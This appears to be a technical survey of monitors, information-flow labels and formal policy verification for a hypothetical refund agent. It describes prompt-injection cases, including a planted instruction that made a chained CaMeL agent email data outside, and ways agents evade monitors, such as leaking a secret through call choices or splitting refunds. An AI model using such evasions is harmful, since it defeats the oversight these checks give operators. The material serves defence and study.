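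| no | deliverable | yes, it can refund, send the email and finish |
| no | undeliverable | yes, it can end the run without a refund |
| yes | not run | no, the address may be undeliverable |
| yes | deliverable | yes, it can send the email and finish |
| yes | undeliverable | no |

The monitor therefore blocks the refund until the agent has checked the address. If the address is undeliverable, the agent can leave the refund to a human colleague.

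### A monitor that gives advice

*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, October 2026) applies this idea to tool-using agents. Language models first translate a company's manual into temporal logic formulas and a separate set of constraints on arguments. MENTOR turns the formulas into a game graph and marks the unsafe calls at each position, along with the calls that bring the agent closer to fulfilling its duties. The graph covers only tools and a few facts about their results. Amounts and names can take too many values for the graph, so an SMT solver handles those. A labeller converts the task description and any free-text results into facts, and it can make errors that the game can't correct.

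When MENTOR blocks a call, it returns a message that names the rule the call would break and suggests a permitted call. For the $80 refund, it would suggest calling check_address first. Without such advice, an agent can fail at a task it could have completed within the rules. In one of Anand and colleagues' tests, DynaGuard, a monitor that uses a language model to judge calls, blocked 50 calls in a row by Google's Gemma 4, many of them repeats. In another test, AgentSpec correctly blocked a business-class booking in 13 of 20 runs, but in five of those 13 the agent never booked the economy flight it was allowed to book.

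Their main measure is the chance that an agent succeeds in all five attempts at a task. On one set of 47 office tasks, Gemma 4 scored 51% without a monitor, 28% with DynaGuard, 47% with Progent, 62% with AgentSpec and 72% with MENTOR. With MENTOR, GPT-5.4 mini rose from 62% to 77% on the same tasks and from 21% to 40% on retail tasks. The developers ran these tests themselves. Standard errors on the office tasks are about seven points, so the gap between AgentSpec and MENTOR could be chance. The general finding that advice helps is more convincing because it appears with several models and sets of tasks.

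MENTOR can't guarantee that the agent will fulfil every duty. For example, the agent can't send a confirmation if the email server rejects every message. The designer has to write an alternative into the rule, such as requiring the agent to either send the email or hand the case to a colleague. MENTOR also prevents the agent from finishing while a duty is open, but only for a fixed number of calls, 25 in these tests, so that runs don't go on forever.

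A more serious limitation for the shop is that MENTOR controls only tool calls. Anand and colleagues write that it isn't suitable for settings that require interaction with people, and a refund agent mostly interacts with people. Their retail and airline agents receive the whole task at the start.

### Blocking, asking, repairing and steering

These systems respond to a forbidden call in four main ways:

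| Response | What it guarantees | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Block the call | The call doesn't run | None |
| Ask a human | The call runs only if the human agrees | None |
| Repair the call | The new call satisfies the rules | None |
| Steer generation | Nothing, without a final check | The probability of each possible next token |

Asking a human suits C2, because C2 requires human approval. It is a poor way to enforce C1 or C3, since a tired colleague can override the limit by clicking "yes". If the shop wants C1 and C3 to hold in every run, the monitor should block any call that would violate them, without asking for approval.

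Repair can produce a call that nobody wanted. If the agent proposes a $620 refund without approval, the nearest permitted amount is $500, which satisfies C2 but leaves the customer $120 short. MENTOR reduces this risk by sending the repaired call back to the agent, which can accept or reject it.

Steering works while the model is still writing the call. Language models write in tokens, short pieces of text, and choose each one according to a set of probabilities. MENTOR can set a token's probability to zero if the token would complete a forbidden tool name or value, and can raise the probability of tokens that lead to a useful call. Agent-C lets the model write a call and, if the solver rejects it, goes back to an earlier point in the text instead of starting again. With Qwen3-8B, a small open model from 2025, this method succeeded on 42.1% of retail tasks, compared with 36.5% for prompting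 the model again, and used fewer tokens.

Companies that sell access to models such as GPT-5 and Claude don't reveal all these probabilities, so with those models Agent-C has to discard the whole call and prompt again. Steering can also let a forbidden call through, because MENTOR restricts each argument separately. Suppose a human has approved a $620 refund on one order, and the agent may refund up to $500 on another. MENTOR allows both order numbers and the amount of $620, so the model can still combine $620 with the second order. MENTOR therefore checks the finished call again before it runs.

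## How can an agent be kept from passing data to the wrong place?

The monitors that enforce C1 to C3 can't enforce C4, the rule that payment data never reaches an outside address. Suppose the shop adds a tool, get_payment, which returns the amount a customer paid and her card number. The monitors allow the agent to call this tool and to email customers. If the agent reads a card number and then emails it, two permitted calls have caused a leak. Searching each email for card numbers helps little, because a model can disguise a number in many ways.

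A cruder rule would forbid all outside email once the agent has called get_payment. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives a very similar rule, no writing to the network after reading a file, as an example of a condition on single traces. A monitor could enforce the email rule, but the agent could then never look up a payment and email the customer about it.

### Labels for secrecy and trust

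Information-flow control is more precise. It labels data and passes the labels on to everything derived from that data. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to agents, using two kinds of label.

The confidentiality label is the set of people who may read the data. If z derives from x and y, only people who may read both may read z:

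readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

The trust label is either "trusted" or "untrusted", and anything derived even partly from untrusted data is untrusted. A stranger's email is untrusted because it may contain a prompt injection.

Since a language model may use anything in its context, its output gets the combined label of everything there.

Before each call, the monitor can apply two rules to these labels:

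- Permitted flow: data may go to a set of recipients R only if R ⊆ readers(data).
- Trusted action: a call with serious consequences may run only if the decision to make it, and any argument that matters, came from trusted data.

C4 needs the permitted-flow rule. The trusted-action rule is awkward for the shop because Costa and colleagues assume that the user is trusted, and the refund agent's user is a customer who may be a fraudster. If the shop labels the customer's messages as untrusted, the trusted-action rule blocks every refund from the first message onward. Under permitted flow, a malicious message can still influence the agent, but it can't make the agent send the card number to anyone outside the number's set of readers.

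Suppose a customer, Ana, asks about her $80 refund. She and the shop may read her messages and the amount, but only the shop may read the card number.

| Step | New data in the model's context | Who may read what the model writes next |
|---|---|---|
| Ana asks about her refund | her message (shop, Ana) | shop, Ana |
| get_payment runs | the amount (shop, Ana) and the card number (shop) | shop |
| The model proposes an email to Ana | none | shop, so the monitor blocks the email |

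The monitor blocks this email even if the model has translated the card number into Finnish, because the label depends on the model's inputs, not on the text it wrote. For the same reason, the monitor blocks an email that contains only "Your $80 is on its way".

The shop can avoid this by keeping the card number out of the model's context. The software around the model stores the number in a variable and shows the model only a name, such as #card_1. Ana is then allowed to read what the model writes, and the confirmation goes out. If the model puts #card_1 in the email, the monitor looks up the variable's label and blocks the call. The model can still pass #card_1 to an internal tool that needs the number.

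### Comparing two runs

The labels serve a more basic goal, which is that nothing an outsider sees should depend on the card number. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, called this noninterference. Take any sequence of commands w, and delete every command that a group G issued. G does not interfere with a user u if, for every w,

output to u after w = output to u after w without G's commands

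For C4, G could be the staff who enter card numbers, and u could be anyone outside the shop. A common variant compares two runs that differ only in the secret, as the earlier condition on timing leaks does.

A single run can't show whether noninterference holds. Suppose Ana's card number ends in 3 and her confirmation email contains the reference digit 3. The email reveals nothing about her card if every customer gets a 3, but it reveals the last digit if the software copies that digit from the card. Telling these cases apart requires knowing what the software would have sent if her card had ended in a different digit.

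Clarkson and Schneider therefore define noninterference as a hyperproperty, which is a set of sets of traces. A system whose possible traces form the set T satisfies an ordinary property P when T ⊆ P, and a hyperproperty H when T ∈ H. If T ⊆ P, every subset of T is also within P, so refinement preserves ordinary properties. But T can belong to H when some of its subsets don't, so refinement may not preserve a hyperproperty.

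For example, a specification might let the reference be any digit. An outsider could then see any of ten emails, whatever the card number, so the specification keeps the number secret. A programmer implements it by copying the card's last digit:

| | Card ends in | Digits the specification allows | Digit the code sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 3 | 0 to 9 | 3 |
| Run 2 | 8 | 0 to 9 | 8 |

The specification allows both runs, so a refinement proof succeeds even though every email now reveals a digit. In a simpler example from Clarkson and Schneider, a system may output 0, 1 or a secret bit, and one refinement always outputs the secret bit.

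This undermines the earlier argument that a proof about an agent free to propose anything also covers the real agent. An agent that may write any email at any time trivially satisfies this form of noninterference, because the set of emails it could send is the same whatever the card number is, but the real agent might still copy the card number into every email.

Refinement preserves some hyperproperties. One is the requirement that any two runs that look the same to an outsider at the start continue to look the same. If every pair of runs in a set meets this requirement, so does every pair in any subset. The specification with the free digit violates it, so the designer has to specify where the digit comes from, such as the order number. But an agent that may write anything also violates it.

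Recording labels in each run avoids the problem by making C4 a condition on single runs. A monitor can then enforce C4, and the argument from an unconstrained agent works again. The proof now depends on the labels being correct.

### What label tracking misses

Costa and colleagues show that their method can enforce explicit secrecy, which is weaker than noninterference. Explicit secrecy requires that any fixed sequence of tool calls have the same effect on public data whatever the secrets are. It does not cover what an outsider can learn from which calls the agent chooses to make.

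Suppose the model has read the card number and has ten stored messages that Ana may read. If it sends her the third message because the first digit is 3, the text itself is harmless and the permitted-flow rule allows the email. Sixteen such emails reveal the whole number. The monitor could also check the label on the decision to send, but that would block every email to Ana once the model has seen the card. Costa and colleagues reject full noninterference because it would have roughly the same effect. Their model also excludes timing and the length of network messages.

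*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) compares Costa and colleagues' FIDES system with a newer tracker, NeuroTaint. In 40 test cases where information travelled through the agent's choices, FIDES missed 23 and NeuroTaint missed three. NeuroTaint's developers built the test set, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but the theory predicts such misses.

Tracking also can't correct a label that was wrong at the start. If a colleague typed a card number into an order's notes, and the shop lets customers read those notes, the monitor will let the agent email the notes to a customer with the card number included.

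### CaMeL and its successors

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, separates planning from reading untrusted text. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. A privileged model sees only the user's trusted request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. A quarantined model, which has no tools, extracts information from untrusted text. An interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter applies rules to those records.

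In one example, the program reads messages from a channel, uses the quarantined model to find Bob's email address in them, and sends Bob the time of a meeting. A malicious message can't add a step to the program, because the privileged model never receives it, but it can still cause the quarantined model to return the attacker's address. The interpreter records that the address came from untrusted text, so a rule that recipients must be trusted blocks the call.

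The refund agent would need a different source of trusted instructions. Its privileged model could work from the shop's written refund procedure, while its quarantined model reads the customer's messages.

AgentDojo, the usual benchmark for these systems, has 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack settings, along with prompt-injection attacks. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks and performs comparably on the tasks. But when Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL on all 97 tasks in September 2026, with Claude Haiku 4.5 and no attacks, it completed only 49. It blocked 26, and in the other 22 the program ran but didn't do what the user wanted. A stronger model would probably write better programs, but some of the blocks come from the rules themselves.

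CaMeLoT adds a model checker that examines the program before any tool runs. It fully reproduces 22 of CaMeL's 28 security rules for AgentDojo. The interpreter enforces most rules about who may read data, because the readers of a file or calendar entry are often unknown when the model writes the program. C4 would therefore still need a check at each call.

CaMeL's guarantee can fail when one agent calls another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three CaMeL agents and asked them to message Julie on Slack with a summary of job applicants. They had planted an instruction in the applicant database to email the data to an outside address. The first two agents correctly treated the database text as untrusted. But the coordinating agent put the summary into its request to the third, which treats all requests as trusted, and the third agent sent the email.

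Multi-CaMeL, the fix proposed by Peters-Gill and colleagues, passes instructions and untrusted data through separate channels. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The last two figures are nearly equal, so the planted instruction is better evidence than these results that a guarantee for each agent doesn't cover the whole system. They ran the agents without any rules about data, so the results provide little evidence about C4.

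### FIDES

FIDES, which Microsoft introduced in May 2025, tracks the labels in the planner, the part of the agent that decides on the next call. It hides a tool result in a variable only when showing the result to the model would make the context's label more restrictive. The model can then query a quarantined model about the variable, or read the variable directly, which gives the context the more restrictive label. FIDES can therefore change its plan after reading a result, whereas a CaMeL program can only choose among branches it already contains.

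With GPT-4o, 152 AgentDojo attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent, and none succeeded once the monitor checked labels. This result is weaker than it seems because the researchers labelled a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, so the labels covered every attack in advance. They also hid data only when it was untrusted, not when it was secret, so they didn't test the arrangement that protects Ana's card number.

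### When labels spread too far

The main objection to label tracking is that labels accumulate until the agent can do almost nothing. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this label explosion, in which every piece of data ends up with every label. In *Ghost in the Agent*, FIDES raised a false alarm in 94 of 140 cases where no information had flowed. The percentage of AgentDojo tasks that GPT-4o completed without attacks shows the cost, and how much of it hiding recovers:

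| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with label checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Hiding data in variables helps in every group of tasks except travel, where the rules already allowed many tools to run on untrusted data and GPT-4o handled the variables badly. With o1, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, FIDES reached 68% in travel. Costa and colleagues report that many of the remaining failures are correct refusals. Some banking tasks, for example, require the agent to follow instructions in a file, which is what an attacker would want it to do.

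Another approach is controlled release, which lets a limited amount of restricted information through. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that agents may be unusable without safe, automatic rules for this. In FIDES, the planner can require the quarantined model to answer only yes or no, and a rule can then allow that answer while blocking free text. A yes/no answer is too short to carry a prompt injection, but it is less safe for secrets, because 54 such answers are enough to identify any 16-digit number. The label on two answers together is still "yes/no", so the shop would need a separate counter to track how many have been released. Costa and colleagues left the yes/no feature out of their AgentDojo tests.

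More precise tracking also reduces the problem. *Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs influenced a call and drops the labels of the rest. With Qwen3-8B as the agent, it removed 50.0% of the unnecessary labels on AgentDojo, but missed real flows in 3.9% of episodes. That miss rate may be acceptable for reducing interruptions, but it is too high for C4, because each miss could leak a card number.

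The last option is to ask a person. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) extends FIDES with Prudentia, a planner that is given the rules and designed to avoid breaking them. Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for untrusted data. If an email lists ten tasks, the user can approve the email once instead of approving ten separate tool calls.

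With o3-mini, Prudentia completed 59.1% of AgentDojo tasks without asking anyone, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for an agent that asks before every consequential action. With o4-mini, it needed about half as many confirmations as FIDES (19.2 versus 36.8 over all completed tasks) and completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% versus 75.7%). The researchers assumed that the person asked to confirm always decides correctly, but they acknowledge that people who see too many prompts start approving them without reading.

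Prudentia has no blanket permission for releasing private data, because Kolluri and colleagues think the decision depends too much on the situation. They prefer a person to approve each call. But if the decision to send private data to an outsider came from trusted data alone, their rules let the agent send it without asking, on the assumption that the user intended it. Neither exception suits C4, which has to hold even when a colleague clicks "yes". If customers need to know which card a refund went to, the shop can have get_payment return only the last four digits and label those as readable by the customer.

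## How can anyone tell that the written rules are the right ones?

A monitor can enforce every rule perfectly and still fail to protect the shop's money as intended. Suppose a customer returns everything from an $800 order. The agent verifies her identity, refunds $400, and then refunds another $400. C1 holds because she passed the identity check. C3 holds because she got back exactly what she had paid. C2 holds because it covers only individual refunds above $500. The shop has therefore paid out $800 without human approval.

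Whether this is a mistake depends on why the shop wanted C2. If it only wanted a person to look at unusually large payments, the rule works. If it wanted to limit how much the agent can give away on its own, the rule fails even without an attacker, because an agent that refunds two returned items separately would get around the limit by accident.

### Asking about the total

An SMT solver can expose the gap, but only if somebody asks about the total and not about a single payment. Suppose nobody has approved anything on the $800 order. Let r be the amount already refunded and a the next refund. The designer asks the solver for values that satisfy all four of these conditions:

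- r ≤ 500 (the limit has held so far)
- 0 < a ≤ 500 (C2 lets the refund through)
- r + a ≤ 800 (so does C3)
- r + a > 500 (the total now exceeds the limit)

The solver returns values such as r = 400 and a = 400. One earlier refund is enough to reach r = 400, so the agent could really do this. (A solver can also pick a starting point that no run ever reaches, so the designer has to check.)

She repairs the rule by replacing a ≤ 500 in the guard with r + a ≤ 500. The second condition now contradicts the fourth, so no values satisfy all of them. Since r starts at zero and the question covers any single step, the total can't exceed $500 without an approval, however many refunds the agent makes.

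If the designer had asked only whether a single refund above $500 could go out without approval, the solver would have found nothing wrong with the original rule. The repaired rule has a similar hole, because a customer with three $500 orders can still get $1,500 back without approval. She could close that too, with a limit per customer or per day, but she has to ask the shop which limit it wants.

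### Four standard checks

Rule sets for access control usually combine permissions with prohibitions. In Cedar, the rule language from AWS, a request x goes through if at least one permission matches it and no prohibition does:

allow(x) = (p₁(x) ∨ … ∨ pₘ(x)) ∧ ¬(f₁(x) ∨ … ∨ fₙ(x))

Here x includes the tool, its arguments and any facts the monitor supplies, such as the customer's tier. Each standard check uses a solver to search for a particular kind of x.

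| Check | The solver looks for | If it finds none |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | any request that the rules allow | the rules block everything |
| Rule that never applies | a request that matches permission i and no prohibition | permission i has no effect |
| Comparison of two versions | a request that the new rules allow and the old rules block | the new rules are no looser |
| Stated property | an allowed request that breaks the property | no permitted request breaks it |

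Finding nothing indicates a problem in the first two rows but is the desired result in the last two. A mistyped prohibition on all refunds above $0 would fail the first check. The gold-tier permission in AWS's example fails the second because a broader prohibition always overrides it. Progent runs the third check whenever a model proposes new rules. Watson (2026), in *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents*, applies similar reasoning to changes in the permissions of long-running agents at NVIDIA.

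A rule set that blocks everything passes the fourth check, so the designer should also list some requests that must succeed, such as an $80 refund to a verified customer, and confirm that the rules allow them.

### From cloud storage to refund rules

Amazon first used this kind of analysis at scale on its cloud customers' access rules. A company that stores files with AWS writes rules about who may read them, often with patterns such as `invoices/*`, and one careless pattern can open the files to the whole internet. Testing can't reliably catch such mistakes because nobody can try every possible request.

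*Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, 2018) describes Zelkova, a program that translates such rules into a formula for an SMT solver. The property to check is also written as a rule set. To show that outsiders can't read a folder, Zelkova checks that the customer's rules allow nothing beyond a reference rule set that admits only insiders, so the fourth check in the table becomes a case of the third. AWS was already running Zelkova many millions of times a day in 2018. Help Net Security notes that AWS uses automated reasoning in two services to determine who can access a customer's resources and whether a storage folder is open to the internet.

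Zelkova's designers had to work with an existing rule language. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) describes a language designed with analysis in mind. It leaves out loops, for example, so that every rule set can be translated exactly into a kind of logic that solvers can decide. When a solver searches for a forbidden request that the rules allow, any request it finds is one that Cedar would really allow, and if it finds none, none exists.

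A more important limitation for the refund agent is that Cedar evaluates each request separately and keeps no record of earlier ones. A Cedar rule can enforce C1 or C3 only if other software provides the identity check result and the amount already refunded on each order. Without that amount, the rule can limit only the size of each payment. Classmethod's *[Update] Policy feature (preview) has been added to Amazon Bedrock AgentCore #AWSreInvent* gives a typical example, a Cedar rule that lets an agent with the right role use a refund tool when the amount is less than 200. That rule would allow 20 refunds of 150 each.

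### Google's verifier

In August 2026 Google released a verifier for its Common Expression Language (CEL), a small language that many programs use for writing conditions. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) explains that Google did this because AI agents now write and rewrite rules themselves. An agent may fit its rules to the existing tests, and those rules may still give badly wrong results on other inputs.

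The verifier can check whether a rewritten rule is equivalent to the original. Google's example is a network rule that loses a pair of brackets. The same slip could happen in a refund rule:

```
original:   (verified && amount <= 500) || (verified && approved)
rewritten:  verified && amount <= 500 || approved
```

CEL applies && ("and") before || ("or"), so the rewritten rule allows an approved refund to a customer who never passed the identity check, which breaks C1. A test suite would miss this unless it included an approved refund for an unverified customer.

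Another check asks whether a condition is true for every input. In Google's example, an engineer assumes that every request uses either a low or a high port (a number that directs network traffic to a particular program) and writes:

```
request.port > 1024 || request.port <= 80
```

The verifier returns port 81 as a counterexample, but neither half of the condition covers any port from 81 to 1024. An engineer who adds an exception only for port 81 leaves the other 943 ports uncovered. Even people who build verifiers write descriptions that don't match their formulas. Google's description of the example puts the low range "under 80", although the formula includes 80, and AWS's documentation made the same kind of mistake with its $500 limit.

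The third kind of check proves that a result follows from stated assumptions. For C2, the designer could assume that the amount is above $500 and no matching approval exists, then assert that the rule returns "false". In Google's example, this check reveals that the first line of a rule set lets privileged software into production before any later line checks for an approval.

Programs that use CEL can add their own functions, and the verifier may have no description of what these do. If a possible violation depends on such a function, the verifier reports "Inconclusive" instead of a violation. Google says this avoids false alarms, which is reasonable for everyday work. For a hard limit, the shop should treat "Inconclusive" as a failure, because the possible violation may be real. The verifier also limits how deeply it examines nested data, so some of its results are bounded like Alloy's.

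### AgentCore Policy and Greenlight

AWS sells this kind of analysis for agents in two products. One, AgentCore Policy, checks each tool call that passes through AWS's gateway against a set of Cedar rules. Developers can write the rules directly or describe them in English. For rules described in English, AWS says a language model drafts the Cedar text and automated reasoning checks the draft for rules that are too permissive, too restrictive or impossible to satisfy.

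Checks like these can detect a rule that permits every call, but not a limit of $5,000 where the shop meant $500, because both are valid limits.

AWS has also added a newer rule language, Dogwood, with software that drafts rules from a company's existing documents. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* acknowledges that starting with handwritten rules is reasonable when there are only a few. That surely applies to C1 to C4.

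AWS Greenlight, in preview since December 2026, covers more of the process. Help Net Security describes it as follows:

1. Greenlight starts by denying the agent access to every tool and network destination, and the company chooses which connections to open.
2. A language model drafts rules from materials that the company selects, such as procedures, security standards and logs of earlier tool calls.
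3. Automated reasoning flags rules that conflict, and routes by which the agent could reach something outside its approved access.
4. Before accepting a change, the company can see which scenarios and which recorded calls it would block.
5. After deployment, Greenlight can propose updates from records of what the agent has been doing, and people approve or reject them.

Millward (2026), in *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance*, adds that the third step looks for combinations of access that together allow an unintended action. This kind of search suits the $800 order, where each refund is harmless alone, but it can flag the two refunds only if some rule or scenario limits their total.

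*AWS creates gateway to 'trust' AI agents* (Mzekandaba, 2026), which covered the launch, describes Greenlight as providing "mathematical certainty through automated reasoning". That certainty extends only to the rules as written. An agent that pays out $800 in two halves breaks none of them, so a customer who had read only about mathematical certainty could easily expect too much. Bice told Computertrends that a proof covers only what the customer has specified and modelled. He also called Greenlight one tool among several and said that AI safety has no miracle solution.

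Bice declined to estimate how long a company would need to turn its procedures into rules. In its announcement, Amazon talks of minutes or hours, but legal and finance departments have their own requirements, which can clash. Greenlight can help find these clashes, but people have to settle them. Garman also seems to expect this to take real work, since Millward quotes him telling an audience of consultants that customers "need your help".

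### Turning prose into formal rules

Most companies already have their rules in ordinary prose, so translating them accurately into a formal language is very important. A translation can follow the formal language's grammar and still misstate the original rule.

The *Planetarium* benchmark (2024) shows how often a valid translation can be wrong. It asks a language model to translate planning problems from English into a formal planning language. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, produced a valid problem 96.1% of the time but the correct one only 24.8% of the time. These figures are a poor estimate of how a current model would do on a refund rule, because models have improved greatly and a rule such as C2 is much shorter than a planning problem. They are still a good reason not to trust a translation merely because the software accepts it.

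Newer figures look far better, but they measure different things. *VeriSafe Agent* (Lee et al., 2025) translates a user's instruction to a phone agent into logical conditions and checks the agent's actions against them. On 300 instructions in 18 apps, the system judged the actions correctly about 94% to 98% of the time. That figure measures the accuracy of the verdicts, and a wrong condition can still give a right verdict, as C2 does whenever the agent refunds an order in a single payment. Each condition in VeriSafe Agent also applies to only one instruction, whereas a mistake in one of the shop's rules would affect every customer.

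AWS advertises a figure of "up to 99%" for Automated Reasoning checks, a related product that compares a chatbot's answers with a company's formal rules. According to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks now include natural language test Q&A generation* (2025), the figure is for detecting correct answers. AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy refinement in Amazon Bedrock* adds that it applies when the translation from natural language into logic is unambiguous. The figure therefore doesn't measure how likely AWS's software is to turn a refund manual into the correct rules. It also excludes ambiguous sentences, such as "Refunds above $500 need approval," which has at least two readings, and these are the sentences a translator is most likely to get wrong.

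The most relevant test, in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026), used Gemini 3 Pro to translate 88 synthetic rules into Cedar. Hong and colleagues had drafted the rules with GPT-5.2 for an agent that works with medical records, extended them with a hazard analysis, and written code by hand for 23 of them. Ordinary software checked each translation for grammatical errors, contradictions and rules that never apply, and a second language model assessed whether the Cedar text matched the meaning of the original. Any guarantee therefore covers only the form of the rules, because the only check on their meaning is a language model's assessment.

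Mondl and colleagues then replayed recorded runs of medical agents through the Cedar rules. Some runs came from ordinary tasks and others from prompts designed to make the agent break a rule. The rules can only block tool calls, so the informative runs are those in which the agent tried to change a record:

| Type of task | Runs with an attempted change | Runs that the rules blocked |
|---|---|---|
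| Adversarial | 99 | 99 |
| Ordinary | 259 | 253 |

They present the high block rates as a sign that the automatic translation covers more of the 88 rules than the handwritten code did. That may be true, but the rates don't show that the rules distinguish bad changes from good ones, because a single rule forbidding all changes to medical records would have blocked 100% in both rows.

The two rules that fired most often, 416 times each, require the agent to restate who the patient is and to obtain confirmation before it changes anything. Hong and colleagues wrote the rules after the benchmark's tasks already existed, so many of the recorded agents may have done neither. In that case, the translation is accurate but the rules don't fit the work. Or perhaps the Cedar version can't reliably detect a confirmation, in which case it would block every change. A replay can't show which explanation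 is right, because a recorded agent can't ask for confirmation and try again.

The block rates also reflect rules that weren't translated from the prose. Mondl and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 add these rules, which it copied from Hong and colleagues' software because the prose didn't contain them. To find out how many of the 88 rules are correct, somebody would have to compare each one with its original on cases that should be allowed as well as cases that should be blocked. The researchers warn that overly restrictive rules make an agent so much less useful that developers switch the protection off.

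### Examples, counterexamples and human review

People who can't read Cedar can still say what should happen in a particular case. The shop's manager can write down 20 situations with the right outcome for each, and software can run them against the rules. A useful set has cases on both sides of every limit:

| Situation | The manager's answer |
|---|---|
| $500 refund, verified customer, no approval | allow |
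| $500.01 refund, verified customer, no approval | block |
| $620 refund, approval for $620 on another order | block |
| second $400 refund on an $800 order, no approval | block |

The original C2 gives the wrong answer in the last row. But the manager will write that row only if she has already thought of splitting a refund, in which case she has little need for the test.

AWS now automates part of this work for its chatbot product. When a test fails, the software looks for the cause and proposes a change to the logic, which a person has to approve. *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) acknowledges that the quality of the results depends on how well the customer has defined the rules. Repairing rules until the tests pass can produce rules that fit only those tests, the risk that Google described. In the extreme case, a program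 could pass the last test by adding a rule that blocks second refunds of exactly $400.

AWS can also generate test questions from the rules. This saves time, but a test generated from a mistaken rule may contain the same mistake. For example, if the rule limits only single payments, a test might present a second $400 refund as correct, and a busy reviewer might agree.

Counterexamples are better at finding cases that nobody thought of. The manager can immediately answer "Should the agent be able to pay $400 twice on this order without asking anyone?", but she might read the formula for C2 ten times and see nothing wrong with it. The solver still needs a property to test, but the property can be much simpler than the rules. "No more than $500 leaves without approval" stays one line even if the shop later adds many rules about tiers, vouchers and holidays.

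The shop could have two people, or two different models, translate its manual into formal rules separately, then use a solver to find a request on which the translations disagree. If one translator reads "refunds above $500" as single payments and the other reads it as the total for the order, the solver might return a second $400 refund on the same order. The manager can then decide which reading she meant. This seems to be the easiest way to find ambiguous sentences, and it would take an afternoon for four short constraints. It misses any mistake that both translators make, which is a real possibility if both are language models with similar training.

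Recorded calls can help identify rules that are too strict. If a proposed rule would have blocked 300 of last month's refunds, it is probably too strict, or the shop has been breaking its own rules. But logs contain only past calls, so they are weak evidence about an attack that nobody has tried.

Google's *Common Expressions For Portable Policy and Beyond* (2024), in a comparison of CEL with Cedar, objected that formal verification treats a proof of behaviour as sufficient evidence of compliance, even though natural-language regulations and policies are often ambiguous. Two years later, Google promised auditors "clear proof of compliance" when it announced its own verifier. The earlier view was nearer the truth, because an auditor can rely on a proof that a rule set has a certain property but still has to judge whether that property is what the regulation requires.

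None of these checks finds a rule that is missing altogether. If nobody has written a limit on store credit, there is no formula to contradict and no second version to compare. A hazard analysis can help find missing rules. Computertrends reports that Greenlight can also suggest rules nobody has written, based partly on agents' past behavior. This should work well when past habits are sound. But if the shop's staff have always split large refunds to avoid asking for approval, the logs will make two payments of $400 look like normal practice.

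## Does the proof still hold when a learned policy chooses the actions?

The proofs of C1 to C3 are about a hypothetical agent that may propose any call at any time. In the shop, a trained model proposes the calls. Nobody fully understands this model, and the shop may replace it next month. The proofs also hold for that model, but only if the software around it meets several conditions.

### Why the model doesn't matter

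A learned policy π can produce only traces through the monitor that the unconstrained chooser can also produce, so the proof about the chooser covers π too. This holds because the monitor's decision depends only on the call and the stored facts, not on what proposed the call.

The proof assumes nothing about the policy π. Retraining the model, replacing it with a competitor's or feeding it a malicious email changes only π, so the proof still holds. It holds even if the model has read the monitor's source code. A successful prompt injection might make the agent propose a refund to a fraudster at every step, which would increase the number of blocked calls but not the number of C1 violations.

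Roboticists have a similar theorem about safety filters, which are monitors that replace a dangerous action with a safe one. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a perfect filter keeps a system safe under any policy that a learning algorithm produces during training.

### What the argument assumes

The argument has four premises:

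- Every consequential action passes through the monitor.
- The facts the monitor uses are true.
- Each tool does what its contract describes.
- The agent can't change the rules or the monitor's records.

If the first premise fails, π can take steps that no chooser behind the monitor could take, so its traces are no longer a subset of the chooser's. The third premise matters because the proof about the chooser relies on the tool contracts. Suppose the payment provider's software times out on a $400 refund, retries and pays twice. The customer gets $800 while the monitor records $400, so C3 can fail even if the model behaves perfectly. The monitor in He and colleagues' system aborts the run when a tool's result breaks its contract, because the proof of the plan relied on that contract. Aborting prevents further damage but doesn't recover the money.

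When a premise fails, the choice of model matters again. *CarryOn* (2026) tests a shield that uses geometric checks to keep a robot from touching obstacles and people's hands. Violations occurred in 6.1%, 17.2%, 22.7% and 26.1% of episodes with four different policies, whereas a perfect shield would have prevented them all. The policy with the lowest rate had also learned from 19,664 demonstrations of safe movement. The shop can't be certain that all four premises hold, so it has good reason to want a well-behaved model even with a monitor in place.

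The argument also doesn't show that the agent is useful. In the *CarryOn* tests, the shield cut violations by the safety-trained policy from 52.6% of episodes to 6.1%. But the share of episodes in which the robot finished its task without a violation only rose from 25.3% to 25.6%, so the robot still failed its task in most of the episodes that the shield made safe.

### When a model supplies the facts

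Suppose the shop adds a rule that the agent may refund opened goods only if the customer has reported a fault. Customers report faults in their own words, so a labeller has to mark each message as "fault reported" or "no fault reported". The proof now shows that the agent never breaks the rule as long as the labels are right.

If each label is right 98% of the time and errors are independent, the chance that 50 labels are all right is

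0.98^50 ≈ 0.36

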